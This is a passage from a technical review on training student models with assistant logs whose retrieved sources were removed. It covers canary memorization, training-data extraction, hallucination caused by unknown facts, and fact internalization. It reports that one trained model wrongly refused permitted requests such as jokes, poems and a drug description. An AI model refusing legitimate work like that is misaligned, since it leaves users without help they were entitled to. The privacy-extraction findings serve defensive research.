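| Cosine decay | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

At a constant learning rate, late canaries have an advantage because less training follows that could overwrite them. Under cosine decay, the steps near the end are so small that eight appearances change the weights very little. The screenshot experiments support this explanation. The researchers also tested each group of canaries there soon after its last appearance, which gave every group about the same time to fade, and exposure under cosine decay still fell from early to late. The two schedules also differed in their total learning rate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the curve's shape.

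When Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on each code twice under cosine decay, codes whose two appearances were 125 training steps apart had higher exposure than codes whose appearances were 16 steps apart. With the wider gap, the learning rate was higher at the first appearance, which may explain the difference.

### The effect of other secrets

A canary's exposure also depends on which other canaries are in the training data. On Banking77, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary appeared four times. When the training data also included canaries that appeared up to 64 times, their median rose to the maximum of 13.29. For canaries that appeared once in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's training data, adding frequently repeated canaries raised the median from 4.11 to 6.99.

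These mixed runs contained more canary examples and fewer ordinary ones, so the comparison does not prove that the canaries influenced each other. A further experiment with Qwen3-4B changed only the order of the examples. The researchers placed a second group of 64 canaries either just before or just after the group they were measuring. Putting the second group first raised exposure for 86% of the measured canaries, with a median increase of 4.77.

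The researchers tested whether the earlier canaries made later codes easier to learn just by teaching the model the format. They replaced the second group, in which each canary appeared eight times, with 512 different canaries that appeared once each. Median exposure in the measured group was 7.21 with the repeated canaries, 1.91 with no second group and 1.16 with the 512 unrepeated ones, so seeing the format was not enough to produce the increase. The control was a single training run, and the cause of the increase remains unknown.

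### A fact that appears once in a large log

Most private facts in an assistant's logs probably appear in one conversation or a few. In the screenshot experiments, codes that appeared once left a measurable trace. Their median exposure was 4.11, which corresponds to a rank of about 1,160 out of 20,000, compared with about 9,300 for codes the model had not trained on. But none of the four models could write any code exactly after one or two appearances.

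Such a trace would still help someone who already had a short list of candidates. The researchers also note that other prompts might recover codes that theirs did not.

These results are difficult to scale up to a real log. The email, Banking77, TAT-QA and screenshot experiments used between about 10,000 and 66,000 training examples, while a large provider could draw on millions of conversations. Sixteen appearances on Banking77 amounted to one example in 625. If the effect depends on the number of appearances, 16 stripped conversations about the Harbour Museum might be enough to teach a student its closing time, even in a log of 10 million. If it depends on their share of the training data, the same log would need 16,000. The experiments varied the number of appearances but kept the size of each training set fixed, so they cannot distinguish these possibilities.

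The training recipe also matters. With four redacted appearances, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached the maximum, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B had a median of only 1.92 and reached the maximum by 16 appearances. The larger model's peak learning rate was one fortieth of the smaller model's. A low learning rate may therefore give rare facts considerable protection, though the two models also differed in other ways.

Real logs resemble the mixed runs in that users ask some questions thousands of times and others once. If frequent facts make rare ones easier to memorize, tests in which every secret appears equally often will underestimate the risk. But real questions vary in wording, while each canary appeared with the same prompt every time, and the hidden-code tests reused that prompt with the code removed.

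### Answers that survive the removal of a document

An earlier study, *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models* (Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2024), found memorization even though the training images contained the answers. The models answered questions about scanned documents such as letters, tickets and reports. After training, the researchers painted over every occurrence of an answer in its image and asked the original question again.

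A model might still answer correctly by inferring the answer from the rest of the document. The researchers therefore trained a second model without the tested documents and counted an answer as memorized only if the first model gave it and the second did not. They checked 4,654 answers by hand to make sure the removal had worked.

Donut, a relatively early model of this type, memorized 63 of those answers (1.4%) when trained on high-resolution images. As the resolution fell, the number rose to 109, 168 and finally 756 (16%). Pinto and colleagues explain that when a model can hardly read an answer, it can reduce its loss more easily by memorizing the answer than by reading it. Blurring a document therefore has much the same effect as redacting the answer, even though the answer is still in the image.

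Some of the memorized answers were names, travel destinations or ticket numbers that occurred in only one of about 40,000 training samples. The model probably saw each sample more than once, because the researchers trained until performance on separate validation data stopped improving, which usually takes several passes. This may explain why it memorized these answers while the screenshot models failed to write any code after one appearance. A name is also easier to produce than a code of eight random characters.

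The 63 answers at high resolution are harder to reconcile with the OpenAI results, where models trained on visible screenshot codes never wrote one from memory. Chance could explain part of the difference. Each screenshot model trained on 72 different codes, and a 1.4% leak rate would produce no recovered codes more than a third of the time. Chance is a less convincing explanation when all four models recovered nothing at any of eight repetition levels, although they all used the same 72 codes. Donut may also have been unable to read some of the small print even at its highest resolution. Whatever the cause, a developer should not assume that keeping the page in the record eliminates memorization.

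Pinto and colleagues also tested what triggers recall. When they removed all text from the image, Donut's count of memorized answers fell from 63 to 26. Paraphrasing the question led to far fewer recovered answers, but several unique personal details still came out. With the original question and an unrelated document, Donut gave 4 memorized answers and Pix2Struct, another document model, gave 21. With the right image and an unrelated question, the researchers recovered nothing. The question was a more important cue than the image in these tests, and it remains in a chat record stripped of retrieved text.

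PaLI-3, a larger model with much broader earlier training, revealed no personal information when it trained at high resolution. To reduce memorization in training, the researchers added a copy of each training example with the answer painted over and the reply changed to say that the answer was not present. This left 2 memorized answers for Donut and none for the other models, and slightly improved performance on the normal task. A missing source can therefore teach a model to abstain, and it pushes the model to memorize only when the training example still contains the answer that the source supported.

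### Personal data that the answer never used

An assistant looking up one booking may read a dozen emails and leave most of their content out of its answer. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied personal data that appears in the input but has no role in the reply. They fine-tuned models to classify synthetic financial documents, extract tumour information from German pathology reports and write follow-up plans from hospital discharge letters. They then gave each model the 50 tokens that preceded a person's name in a training document and checked whether it continued with the name.

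They conclude that such memorization is a persistent risk. But the increases over the same models before fine-tuning are small or absent. For Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, the number of names completed correctly in the financial documents rose from 3,402 to 3,601, while the number of different names fell from 1,758 to 1,720. The original model could already guess so many names partly because synthetic documents tend to reuse ones such as "John Doe". In the discharge letters, it completed one name before fine-tuning and one after.

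A stronger test also supplied the first letter of the name. In the discharge letters, correct completions rose from 25 to an average of 45.6 over five training runs, but the number of different names fell from 15 to 14. Across all types of personal data in the letters, including dates and postcodes, correct completions in the ordinary test fell from 2,148 to 1,378. However, fine-tuning made the model more confident about the names in the discharge letters, an effect that counting exact completions does not measure.

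Repetition also mattered much less here. How often a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Details in the letters' headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the learning rate was about ten times higher. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and a detail's usefulness to the task matter more than frequency. That fits the OpenAI results, in which hundreds of repetitions had almost no effect when the model did not need to remember the code.

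The comparison is limited because Szep and colleagues do not specify whether the loss excluded the input. They trained with TRL, the Hugging Face library whose default for this setting depends on the data format. They masked personal data in the discharge letters' target replies to avoid training on it directly, but if the loss covered the whole document, the model was still trained directly on the names in the input.

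Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, planted the same invented signature in 100 emails and trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on them. Prompted with the sender's name, the model reproduced the full signature in all 100 attempts. When they masked the signature, excluding it from the loss, the model reproduced the full signature in none. Masking may be less effective against an attacker who can tamper with the training data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that masking reduced but did not eliminate the recovery of training questions in such an attack.

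If Szep and colleagues did mask the input, the small increases they found agree with the OpenAI results. If they did not, the names were part of the training target, and the study provides little evidence about text that a model only reads. In either case, the names were irrelevant to the replies, so the results do not apply to a booking reference that an assistant finds in one of those dozen emails and repeats in its answer.

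## Experiments that train on answers written with retrieval

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) was an early and direct test of training a student on answers written with retrieval, and the student became slightly less accurate. One might expect the student to end up knowing more, because a model that can look things up writes more accurate answers than the same model working from memory. The planted-secret experiments also suggest that a student can memorize details its input lacks, given enough repetition.

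### Biographies written with Wikipedia at hand

Lin and colleagues had Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta not yet trained as an assistant, answer requests of the form "Tell me a bio of" a named person. They chose 500 people for training, some famous and some obscure. A larger chat model wrote biographies of five of them as examples for the prompt. For each of the other 495, Llama-2 7B wrote ten biographies from memory and ten more with the ten most relevant Wikipedia passages in its input.

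The researchers then fine-tuned the same model separately on each set. Each training pair contained only the request and the biography, so the Wikipedia-backed set consisted of stripped records.

They had the resulting models write biographies of 183 other people and scored them with an automated measure called FActScore. FActScore breaks a biography into single facts, checks each one against Wikipedia and reports the percentage that are correct. Only the model in the second row of the table had passages to read during the test.

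| Model | FActScore | Correct facts per biography | Errors per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model, with Wikipedia passages | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written with Wikipedia | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Preference training on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
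| Preference training that favored Wikipedia-backed biographies over those from memory | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Retrieval raised the teacher's score from 39.1 to 55.4. The fair baseline for the student is 37.9, because fine-tuning the model even on its own biographies lowered its score by about a point. Training on the Wikipedia-backed biographies instead gave a score of 35.7. The number of correct facts hardly changed, but the student made about two more errors per biography. The drop in score is small, and Lin and colleagues give no margin of error for it, so it would be weak evidence on its own.

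The last row is much harder to put down to chance. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, by minimizing

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ is the rejected one, and p_ref is the model before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in the model's probabilities. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, so the student learns whatever distinguishes the two. The preferred biographies probably differed mainly in details that the model could supply only with Wikipedia in its input. After this training, the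 student made 34.9 errors per biography and got fewer facts right than the base model.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the retrieval-backed biographies contained information the model did not have, so training on them encouraged it to state things it was unfamiliar with. The test design fits this explanation, because none of the 183 test people were among the 495 in the training data, and facts about the 495 could not directly help the student. The student could, however, learn to give exact dates, employers and prizes in a biography whether or not it knew them. A student trained on many stripped answers about museums might similarly give a closing time for a museum it knows nothing about.

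For the same reason, the pilot cannot show how much the student learned about the 495 people. The student may have learned many facts about them while becoming less reliable about everyone else.

Retrieval did help when the researchers used it to grade answers. For the fifth row, the model wrote several biographies of each person from memory, FActScore compared them with Wikipedia, and training favored those with higher scores. The resulting score of 41.6 was the best of any student in the pilot. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports a related benefit from reinforcement learning in which the reward depended on whether retrieved documents contradicted the model's answer. In short-answer tests, the trained models replaced 20% to 50% of their wrong answers with "I do not know" and kept most of their correct ones.

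Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned the much larger Llama-2 70B on 3,200 answers written by people. Its FActScore on biographies fell from 53.1 to 44.7. Correct facts per biography rose from 15.3 to 21.1, but errors rose from 13.5 to 26.8. When the researchers replaced the human answers to factual requests with the model's own, the score rose to 49.5. Retrieval-backed answers may cause the same problem as human ones, since both come from a writer who had information that the model being trained lacks.

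### Facts that are new to the model

Biographies mix facts a model knows with facts it doesn't, which makes the cause of the errors hard to isolate. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) separated the two kinds of fact in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on short questions with a single answer, such as who founded an organization.

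To test whether the model could already answer a question, the researchers asked it with ten different sets of examples in the prompt. For each set, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. If all 170 answers were wrong, they classed the fact as unknown. They then varied the share of unknown facts in a training set of fixed size and gave the model a closed-book test on other questions, with no retrieval or supporting text.

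The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. At that point, the unknown examples had done almost no harm. The harm came later, as the model went on to learn them. A simple linear formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

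N is the number of examples of each kind that the model has learned so far, |D| is the size of the training set, and accuracy is a percentage. If half the training facts are unknown, learning all the unknown ones lowers accuracy on questions about other facts by about 4 points. Accuracy fell much further in a model trained only on unknown facts. On questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning, it scored 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes through the training set.

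Gekhman and colleagues attribute the result of the biography pilot to new facts in the retrieved text. Their experiments also suggest that the side effect tends to appear as the model learns those facts. A provider that makes only one or two passes through its logs may therefore stop before its student model has learned most of the looked-up facts, and before they do much damage. Popular questions would be an exception, because their answers recur many times within a single pass.

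The researchers also tried keeping the unknown questions but changing their answers to "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model attempted was then 61.8% and did not fall with further training. The model attempted only 58.7% of the questions at the early stopping point and 55.6% at the end.

### Learned habits and damaged memories

Lin and colleagues attribute the errors to a habit of stating details without knowing them. A model might also make more errors because learning new facts damages its knowledge of old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared these explanations, mostly using Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model. They first reproduced the earlier effect. As the model learned 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points from a peak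 of 93%. Accuracy did not fall when the model trained only on known facts.

Kaplan and colleagues next taught the model invented facts about two kinds of entity. Some had plausible names, such as a fictional city called Bergadena, and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb42. Facts about entities with plausible names caused forgetting that grew sharply with the number of facts, while facts about entities with random identifiers caused almost none, even with a million facts. Both kinds should have done similar harm if the model were just learning to answer without knowledge. The researchers conclude that the main cause is interference between new facts and stored ones that the model represents in similar ways.

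A learned habit is still possible in the biography pilot. Kaplan and colleagues counted wrong answers to questions the model had previously got right, but a biography can also contain invented details about someone the model never knew much about. FActScore counts both kinds of error together. Training on stripped answers could cause either kind, since a museum's name looks a lot like the names of other museums.

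Kaplan and colleagues cut the forgetting from 15 points to about 2 by penalizing the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself. The model still learned nearly all the new facts, so the penalty protects old knowledge but doesn't prevent internalization. When they trained only the *attention* layers, which move information between tokens, the model learned 1% of the unknown facts, compared with 94.6% in ordinary fine-tuning, and kept 93.1% accuracy on the facts outside the training set.

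The harm from fine-tuning on unknown facts also depends on the type of fact. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the details of 2,000 of them and then fine-tuned it on questions. When every birth-year question in the fine-tuning data was about a person the model had never encountered, the model's accuracy on the birth years of people it knew fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Its accuracy on death years, where the training questions were still about familiar people, fell only from 65.0% to 61.8%. Even a small number of unknown facts reduced accuracy considerably when the training data contained no known facts of the same type.

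Search-backed answers could easily create this situation. Assistants search for things that change, such as opening hours and prices, so a student model might be trained on hundreds of closing times, hardly any of which it could already give correctly. If the result carries over, the student would lose the most accuracy on the kinds of fact users rely on search for.

Researchers disagree about where in the model the damage occurs. Dang and colleagues found that as the share of unknown facts rose, the model's attention gave less weight to the person's name in the question. A final stage of training on known facts, amounting to 20% of the data, restored most of the lost accuracy. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 44 million parameters from scratch on invented biographies, then fine-tuned them on new people. Knowledge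 of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, well before the models had learned much about the new ones, but the attention patterns barely changed. A toy network with no attention layers behaved in much the same way. Zucchet and colleagues therefore locate the damage in the feed-forward layers, which store many of a model's facts.

Kaplan and colleagues' results fit that account, because training only the feed-forward layers caused almost as much forgetting as training the whole model. But Dang and colleagues reduced hallucinations by penalizing changes to the output of the attention layers, so attention layers may also contribute. The collapse Zucchet and colleagues saw was much faster than the damage in PaLM 2-S, possibly because their models were tiny and most of their fine-tuning runs included no familiar people.

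According to *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), a drop in closed-book accuracy may mean that the fact is gone from the weights, or that the model still recognizes it but fails to produce it.

### Sorting ordinary answers into known and unknown claims

An assistant's answer can contain a dozen claims, some of which the student model has already learned. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) developed a way to separate those claims from the rest. They applied it to the first English request and answer from each of 3,468 conversations in OASST1, a collection written by volunteers. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model that had not yet been trained as an assistant.

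A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, split each answer into claims, 18.5 on average. It set aside the 38% that required no factual knowledge, such as opinions and simple inferences from the request. For each remaining claim, it wrote five questions, and the student answered each question twice from memory. GPT-5 mini then judged whether each of the ten answers supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. A claim counted as known if at least two questions received a supporting answer and no more than two received a contradicting one.

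By this test, the student knew 79.4% of the 39,853 factual claims. The figure for OLMo 3 7B, another open model, was 80.7%.

The test measures what the student can recall, whether or not the claim is true. One answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten of the student's answers gave 27%, dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy, so the claim counted as unknown. The method can also misjudge what a model knows. A claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596 failed because three answers named the wrong city, although nine of the ten gave the right year.

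Volunteers wrote the OASST1 answers. Becker and colleagues did not measure the known share for answers written with a search tool. That share is probably well below 79.4%, at least for the facts that prompted the search, because assistants tend to search when their weights lack the answer. Some volunteers may also have looked things up, in which case part of OASST1 already resembles a set of stripped records.

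### Changing only the share of known claims

To test whether unknown claims cause hallucinations, Becker and colleagues made three versions of the training data. All three had the same requests, with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals, but the researchers kept different claims in the ordinary answers. All the remaining factual claims were known to the student in one version, half were in another, and none were in the third. The researchers tested each trained model on 500 requests from WildHalu, which cover a wide range of real-world topics, and 500 requests for biographies. The percentages below exclude refusals.

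| Known share of factual claims in training | WildHalu: claims supported | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: claims supported | Biographies: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 97 | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 45 | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 22 | 39.1% | 4 |

Training only on known claims produced the most reliable answers. The datasets in which half or all of the claims were unknown produced less reliable answers, with almost no difference between the two. That differs from the linear decline in the experiments with PaLM 2-S, though three data points cannot establish the shape of a curve.

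Every model's training data included 302 examples of declining to answer. The model whose other training answers stayed within its knowledge refused 214 of the 500 biographies, while the one whose answers went beyond it refused only 4. Examples of refusal apparently have little effect if the rest of the data trains the student to answer whether or not it knows the facts. This is the closest evidence for the habit that Lin and colleagues proposed, and it comes from ordinary assistant data.

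The comparison has two weaknesses. Unknown claims were rarer, so the training answers in the 0% version were shorter, averaging 12.6 claims compared with 16.5 in the 100% version. The model that refused to write 214 biographies probably skipped the hardest people, which would have raised its percentage even if it wrote no better about the others.

### The price of Recall Rewrite

Becker and colleagues recommend *Recall Rewrite*, a method that removes unknown claims from the training answers. GPT-5 mini rewrites each answer without those claims, or replaces the answer with a refusal if too little remains. They compared a model trained on the rewritten answers with one trained on the originals.

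| | Standard fine-tuning | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| WildHalu: claims supported | 76.6% | 84.2% |
| WildHalu: number of supported claims | 8,059 | 6,157 |
| WildHalu: refusals out of 500 | 2 | 55 |
| Biographies: claims supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Biographies: number of supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Biographies: refusals out of 500 | 4 | 252 |

On biographies, the method removed about half of the correct information along with the errors. The FActScore rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but this version of the measure gives every refusal a perfect score. Becker and colleagues attribute the increase to the model being more cautious, and warn against reading it as evidence that the model writes more accurately while giving as much information.

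A fairer comparison uses only the 248 people both models wrote about. For them, the average number of false claims fell from 15.6 to 8.0 and the average number of true claims from 14.7 to 10.3, so the share of claims that were true rose from about 49% to 56%. More than half of the apparent gain on biographies therefore came from declining to write about harder subjects.

Most of those refusals were sensible, since fewer than 40% of the standard model's claims were true in 224 of the 252 cases. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision. If anything, automated scoring overstates the accuracy of such answers, because the checker marks vague statements about an invented career as true, such as that the person has released several albums.

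Other refusals were plainly mistakes. The Recall Rewrite model declined to describe Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, although all 21 claims in the standard model's answer were correct. On an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 requests, many of them for jokes, poems and riddles. The rewritten training data included refusals of similar requests, and the model seems to have generalized from them.

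Becker and colleagues also tested the remedy from *FLAME*, in which the student trains on its own answers to factual requests. It did no better than standard fine-tuning, with FActScores of 74.4 on WildHalu and 33.4 on biographies, compared with 74.4 and 34.1. Training a model on its own answers may reinforce the mistakes in them. When they checked the answers against Wikipedia and removed unsupported claims before training, the share of supported claims on biographies rose to 42.3%. In the earlier pilot, too, retrieval helped when it was used to filter what the student could already write.

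They did not repeat the pilot's central comparison, which trained one model on answers written with and without retrieval. That evidence still comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model writing biographies. Newer and larger models store more facts, so fewer of the retrieved facts would be new to them, but they would still lack information about events after their training ended.

### Documents in the record and sources in the answer

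Keeping the source documents in the training examples should solve the problem if their absence is the only cause. In *PrismRAG*, Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025) trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on answers with the source documents still in the input and the loss computed only on the response. They tested the model on 12 sets of questions, again with documents, and scored it as the percentage of accurate answers minus the percentage of hallucinated ones.

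Training on the final answers alone lowered the average score from 78.4% to 73.1%. When the training data also included distracting passages and responses that worked through the documents step by step, the score rose to 83.8%. A training record that keeps its retrieved documents can therefore still make a model worse at using documents if the answer does not show how it follows from them. The tests always supplied documents, so they do not show what the student models would have stated from memory.

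A student model trained on search-backed answers might also learn to cite sources it has not read, much as the agents that Liu and colleagues trained cited guidance that was not in their input. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Becker and colleagues counted invented citations or false claims of having searched. FActScore would not detect the difference between "8 p.m." and "8 p.m., according to the museum's website" if the time was correct.

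Another reason to expect the problem is a finding by Kang and colleagues (2024), described by Gekhman and colleagues: when a fine-tuned model meets an unfamiliar question, its answer imitates the answers paired with unfamiliar examples in training. In stripped search records, the answers paired with unfamiliar examples are often the ones that mention a source.

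## Which retrieved knowledge the student keeps and can use

An assistant may retrieve the date of an earthquake, the price of a train ticket, a user's booking reference or a guide to resetting a router. A student that trains on the resulting answers probably won't keep all of these equally well. How well it keeps each one seems to depend mostly on how often the same item comes up and whether the right answer changes with the situation.

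In *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights*, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) compared different kinds of knowledge directly. They had three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters operate a simulated phone, recorded the attempts and cut the recordings into small items. Each model then received the same items either as notes in its input or through fine-tuning, and attempted new tasks. The last column of the table gives the success rate after fine-tuning minus the success rate with notes, in percentage points.

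| Item | Recurrence | Dependence on the situation | Fine-tuning minus notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locator (where a button or field is) | 0.39 | 0.10 | +4.9 |
| Lesson (an action that failed and one that later worked) | 0.45 | 0.53 | +1.5 |
| State fact (a condition an action requires) | 0.32 | 0.56 | −4.1 |
| Procedure (a short series of steps) | 0.05 | 0.66 | −4.2 |

Recurrence, r, is the average share of unrelated tasks in the same app in which an item came up again. Dependence on the situation is

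$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{a_{\text{loose}}}{a_{\text{exact}}}$$

where a_exact is how often two occurrences of an item agree when the phone is in almost the same state, and a_loose is how often they agree when the states are only roughly similar. A search field that never moves scores 0.

Wu and colleagues fitted a simple rule to these measurements, under which fine-tuning should beat notes when 11.29r − 5.73κ − 1.28 is positive. When they fitted the rule without one family of models, it predicted the better route for that family every time, in 24 cases overall. These cases are the same four kinds of item measured repeatedly, so they are weaker evidence than 24 independent cases would be. A better test split the lessons and the state facts into halves by how often they recurred. On all three models, fine-tuning worked better for the more frequent half and notes for the less frequent one.

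A museum's address resembles a locator because many people need it and it is the same for all of them. A booking reference is closer to a state fact. The analogy is loose, because Wu and colleagues measured success at operating a phone, not recall of facts.

### Public facts that stay the same

Experiments that deliberately train documents into a model's weights give an idea of how much a student could learn. In *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. The teacher was the model with an article in its input, and the student was the same model with only the question. Training on the teacher's answers, the arrangement closest to stripped records, brought the student to about 78% accuracy without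 the articles. On-policy training, in which the student writes the practice answers, needed about five times as much training text to reach that accuracy but levelled off at a higher score.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on undergraduate chemistry questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers raised its accuracy from 34.2% to 65.0%. From the same starting point, their own method, in which the student writes most of each practice answer and the teacher takes over wherever the two strongly disagree, raised it to 73.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning's gain was more than three quarters as large, although these questions test reasoning as well as recall.

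Gains were smaller on a broader collection of documents. In *Inject, Align, Recover*, ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers drawn from the documents raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on 750 new questions from 47.2% to 56.4%. A staged method that also trained the model to reconstruct the documents reached 62.8%. The new questions could cover facts that no training answer mentioned, which probably explains much of the difference from the Wikipedia result.

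Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 74.8% to 44.0%. The staged method ended by merging the trained model with the original, which brought the score back to 74.5%.

### The same fact under another form of question

All these scores depend on how the test prompts for a fact. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on invented countries and capitals. They first trained one copy on 1,000 capitals given only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B", and the other on the same capitals in five forms, including a question and a dialogue. They then trained both copies on 1,000 new capitals given only as statements. The table shows how often each copy correctly completed prompts about the new capitals.

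| Prompt | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |

The two copies had learned the new facts equally well, but the one trained only on statements could hardly produce them unless the prompt ended much like the training sentence. It completed "The capital city of X is" correctly 88.5% of the time. Its score on the list form stayed at zero even with four times as much training on the new facts.

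The weights did contain the missing answers. A model predicts each token from a long list of numbers it has computed, called its *hidden state*. Jang and colleagues took the hidden state that the statement prompt produced just before the answer and inserted it while the model was processing the list prompt. Accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%.

The practice in the first stage did not have to be accurate, because the model carried over a way of responding to a form of request. When the practice paired every country with the wrong capital, the model still retrieved the new capitals in 68% of tests, averaged over the two prompts that end in a colon. When the practice used currencies instead of capitals, the figure was 94%.

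Commercial assistants have been trained extensively to answer questions, so a complete failure like the one in the table is unlikely. But the words immediately before the answer mattered most in these experiments, and a stripped record trains the closing time after one particular phrase, such as "The Harbour Museum closes on Thursdays at". A tester who asks for the time in a table or a one-word reply might get a wrong answer from a student that would complete the original sentence correctly. A closed-book test in a single wording can therefore show that a student has retained a fact, but a wrong answer is weak evidence that the fact is absent.

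A model can also state a fact without being able to use it. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked questions that required the fact, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. When the models had trained on the same statement in two fixed formats, the share of answers containing the relevant fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. With 24 varied examples per fact, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points.

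### Later training and facts that change

A student may learn a fact and then lose it as training continues. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 20 invented facts one at a time, starting each round from the weights produced by the previous one, and then tested it on the first 19.

| How each fact was taught | Accuracy on the first 19 facts |
|---|---|
| One statement, repeated in two formats | 1% |
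| Distillation on answers by a teacher that had the fact in its prompt | 13% |
| On-policy distillation | 27% to 31% |
| 24 varied examples | 46% |

The 13% figure is the closest equivalent to stripped records, although the sequence is harsher than a real log, which mixes many facts in every batch. The sequence resembles a provider repeatedly updating the same model on small sets of new material.

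A further experiment separated the effect of how a fact is first taught from the effect of how later facts are taught. The researchers taught the model one fact, then the same ten others. The model correctly answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact when the later facts came as repeated statements, and 44% to 48% when they came as varied examples. How the researchers had taught the first fact made no clear difference. Whether a student retains the museum's closing time may depend less on the original conversations than on what the developer trains it on afterwards.

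A model could retain a trace of a fact even after failing every question about it. Across 54 cases in which a model taught with repeated statements could no longer answer any question about a fact, the log-probability of the original statement kept a median of 69% of its increase from training. Measuring the model's probabilities might therefore reveal traces that questions miss.

When a fact changes, an old answer in the weights can conflict with a current page in the input. Wu and colleagues created this conflict by training models on an old version of a set of apps and testing them on the new one. Training on the old version lowered success by 8.4 points compared with the untrained model. Giving the untrained model notes about the new version raised its success by 3.3 points. When both had these notes, the model trained on the old version scored between 2.7 and 12.7 points below the untrained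 model.

They also recorded what the models did at the first step where the two versions required different actions. For items that recurred rarely, the models followed the note in 52% of cases and their old training in 34%. For items that recurred often, they followed the note in 43% and their old training in 21%, and did something else in the remaining 36%. Heavy practice therefore made the models less likely to follow either one. A search assistant may handle the conflict better than these models did, because copying a closing time from a page is probably easier than abandoning a learned action on a screen.

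### Knowledge tied to one person or situation

The clearest evidence on situational knowledge comes from *Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026), which studied a simulated robot arm that had to reach within 5 centimetres of a cube. Tu pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and main tests before training any student. The teacher was Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. At the start of each episode, it retrieved written lessons and camera images from its own similar past attempts. Tu fine-tuned copies of the same model on the teacher's moves to make the students, then tested each student 100 times.

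A student whose training text included the teacher's thoughts and the gist of the retrieved lessons succeeded 26 times, while a student trained only on the moves succeeded 25 times. The study uses this 1-point difference to measure what distilling the memory added. The difference is weaker evidence than it appears because both students imitated a teacher that was using its memory, so the comparison measures only the benefit of putting the lessons into the training text. The test also had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a real improvement of 10 points. Tu withdrew the claim that memory had moved into the weights but did not claim to have disproved it.

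Supplying the memory at run time had a much larger effect. One student went from 15 successes to 49, a gain of 34 points with identical weights. This comparison was exploratory, and the student was the weakest of the four when tested without memory. In the registered comparison, that student with memory scored 23 points higher than the student trained on the lessons. In follow-up tests, the memory raised the other three students by 27 to 36 points, and the original model with the memory and no extra training succeeded 48 times. On a harder task, the gain was only 6 points and not statistically significant.

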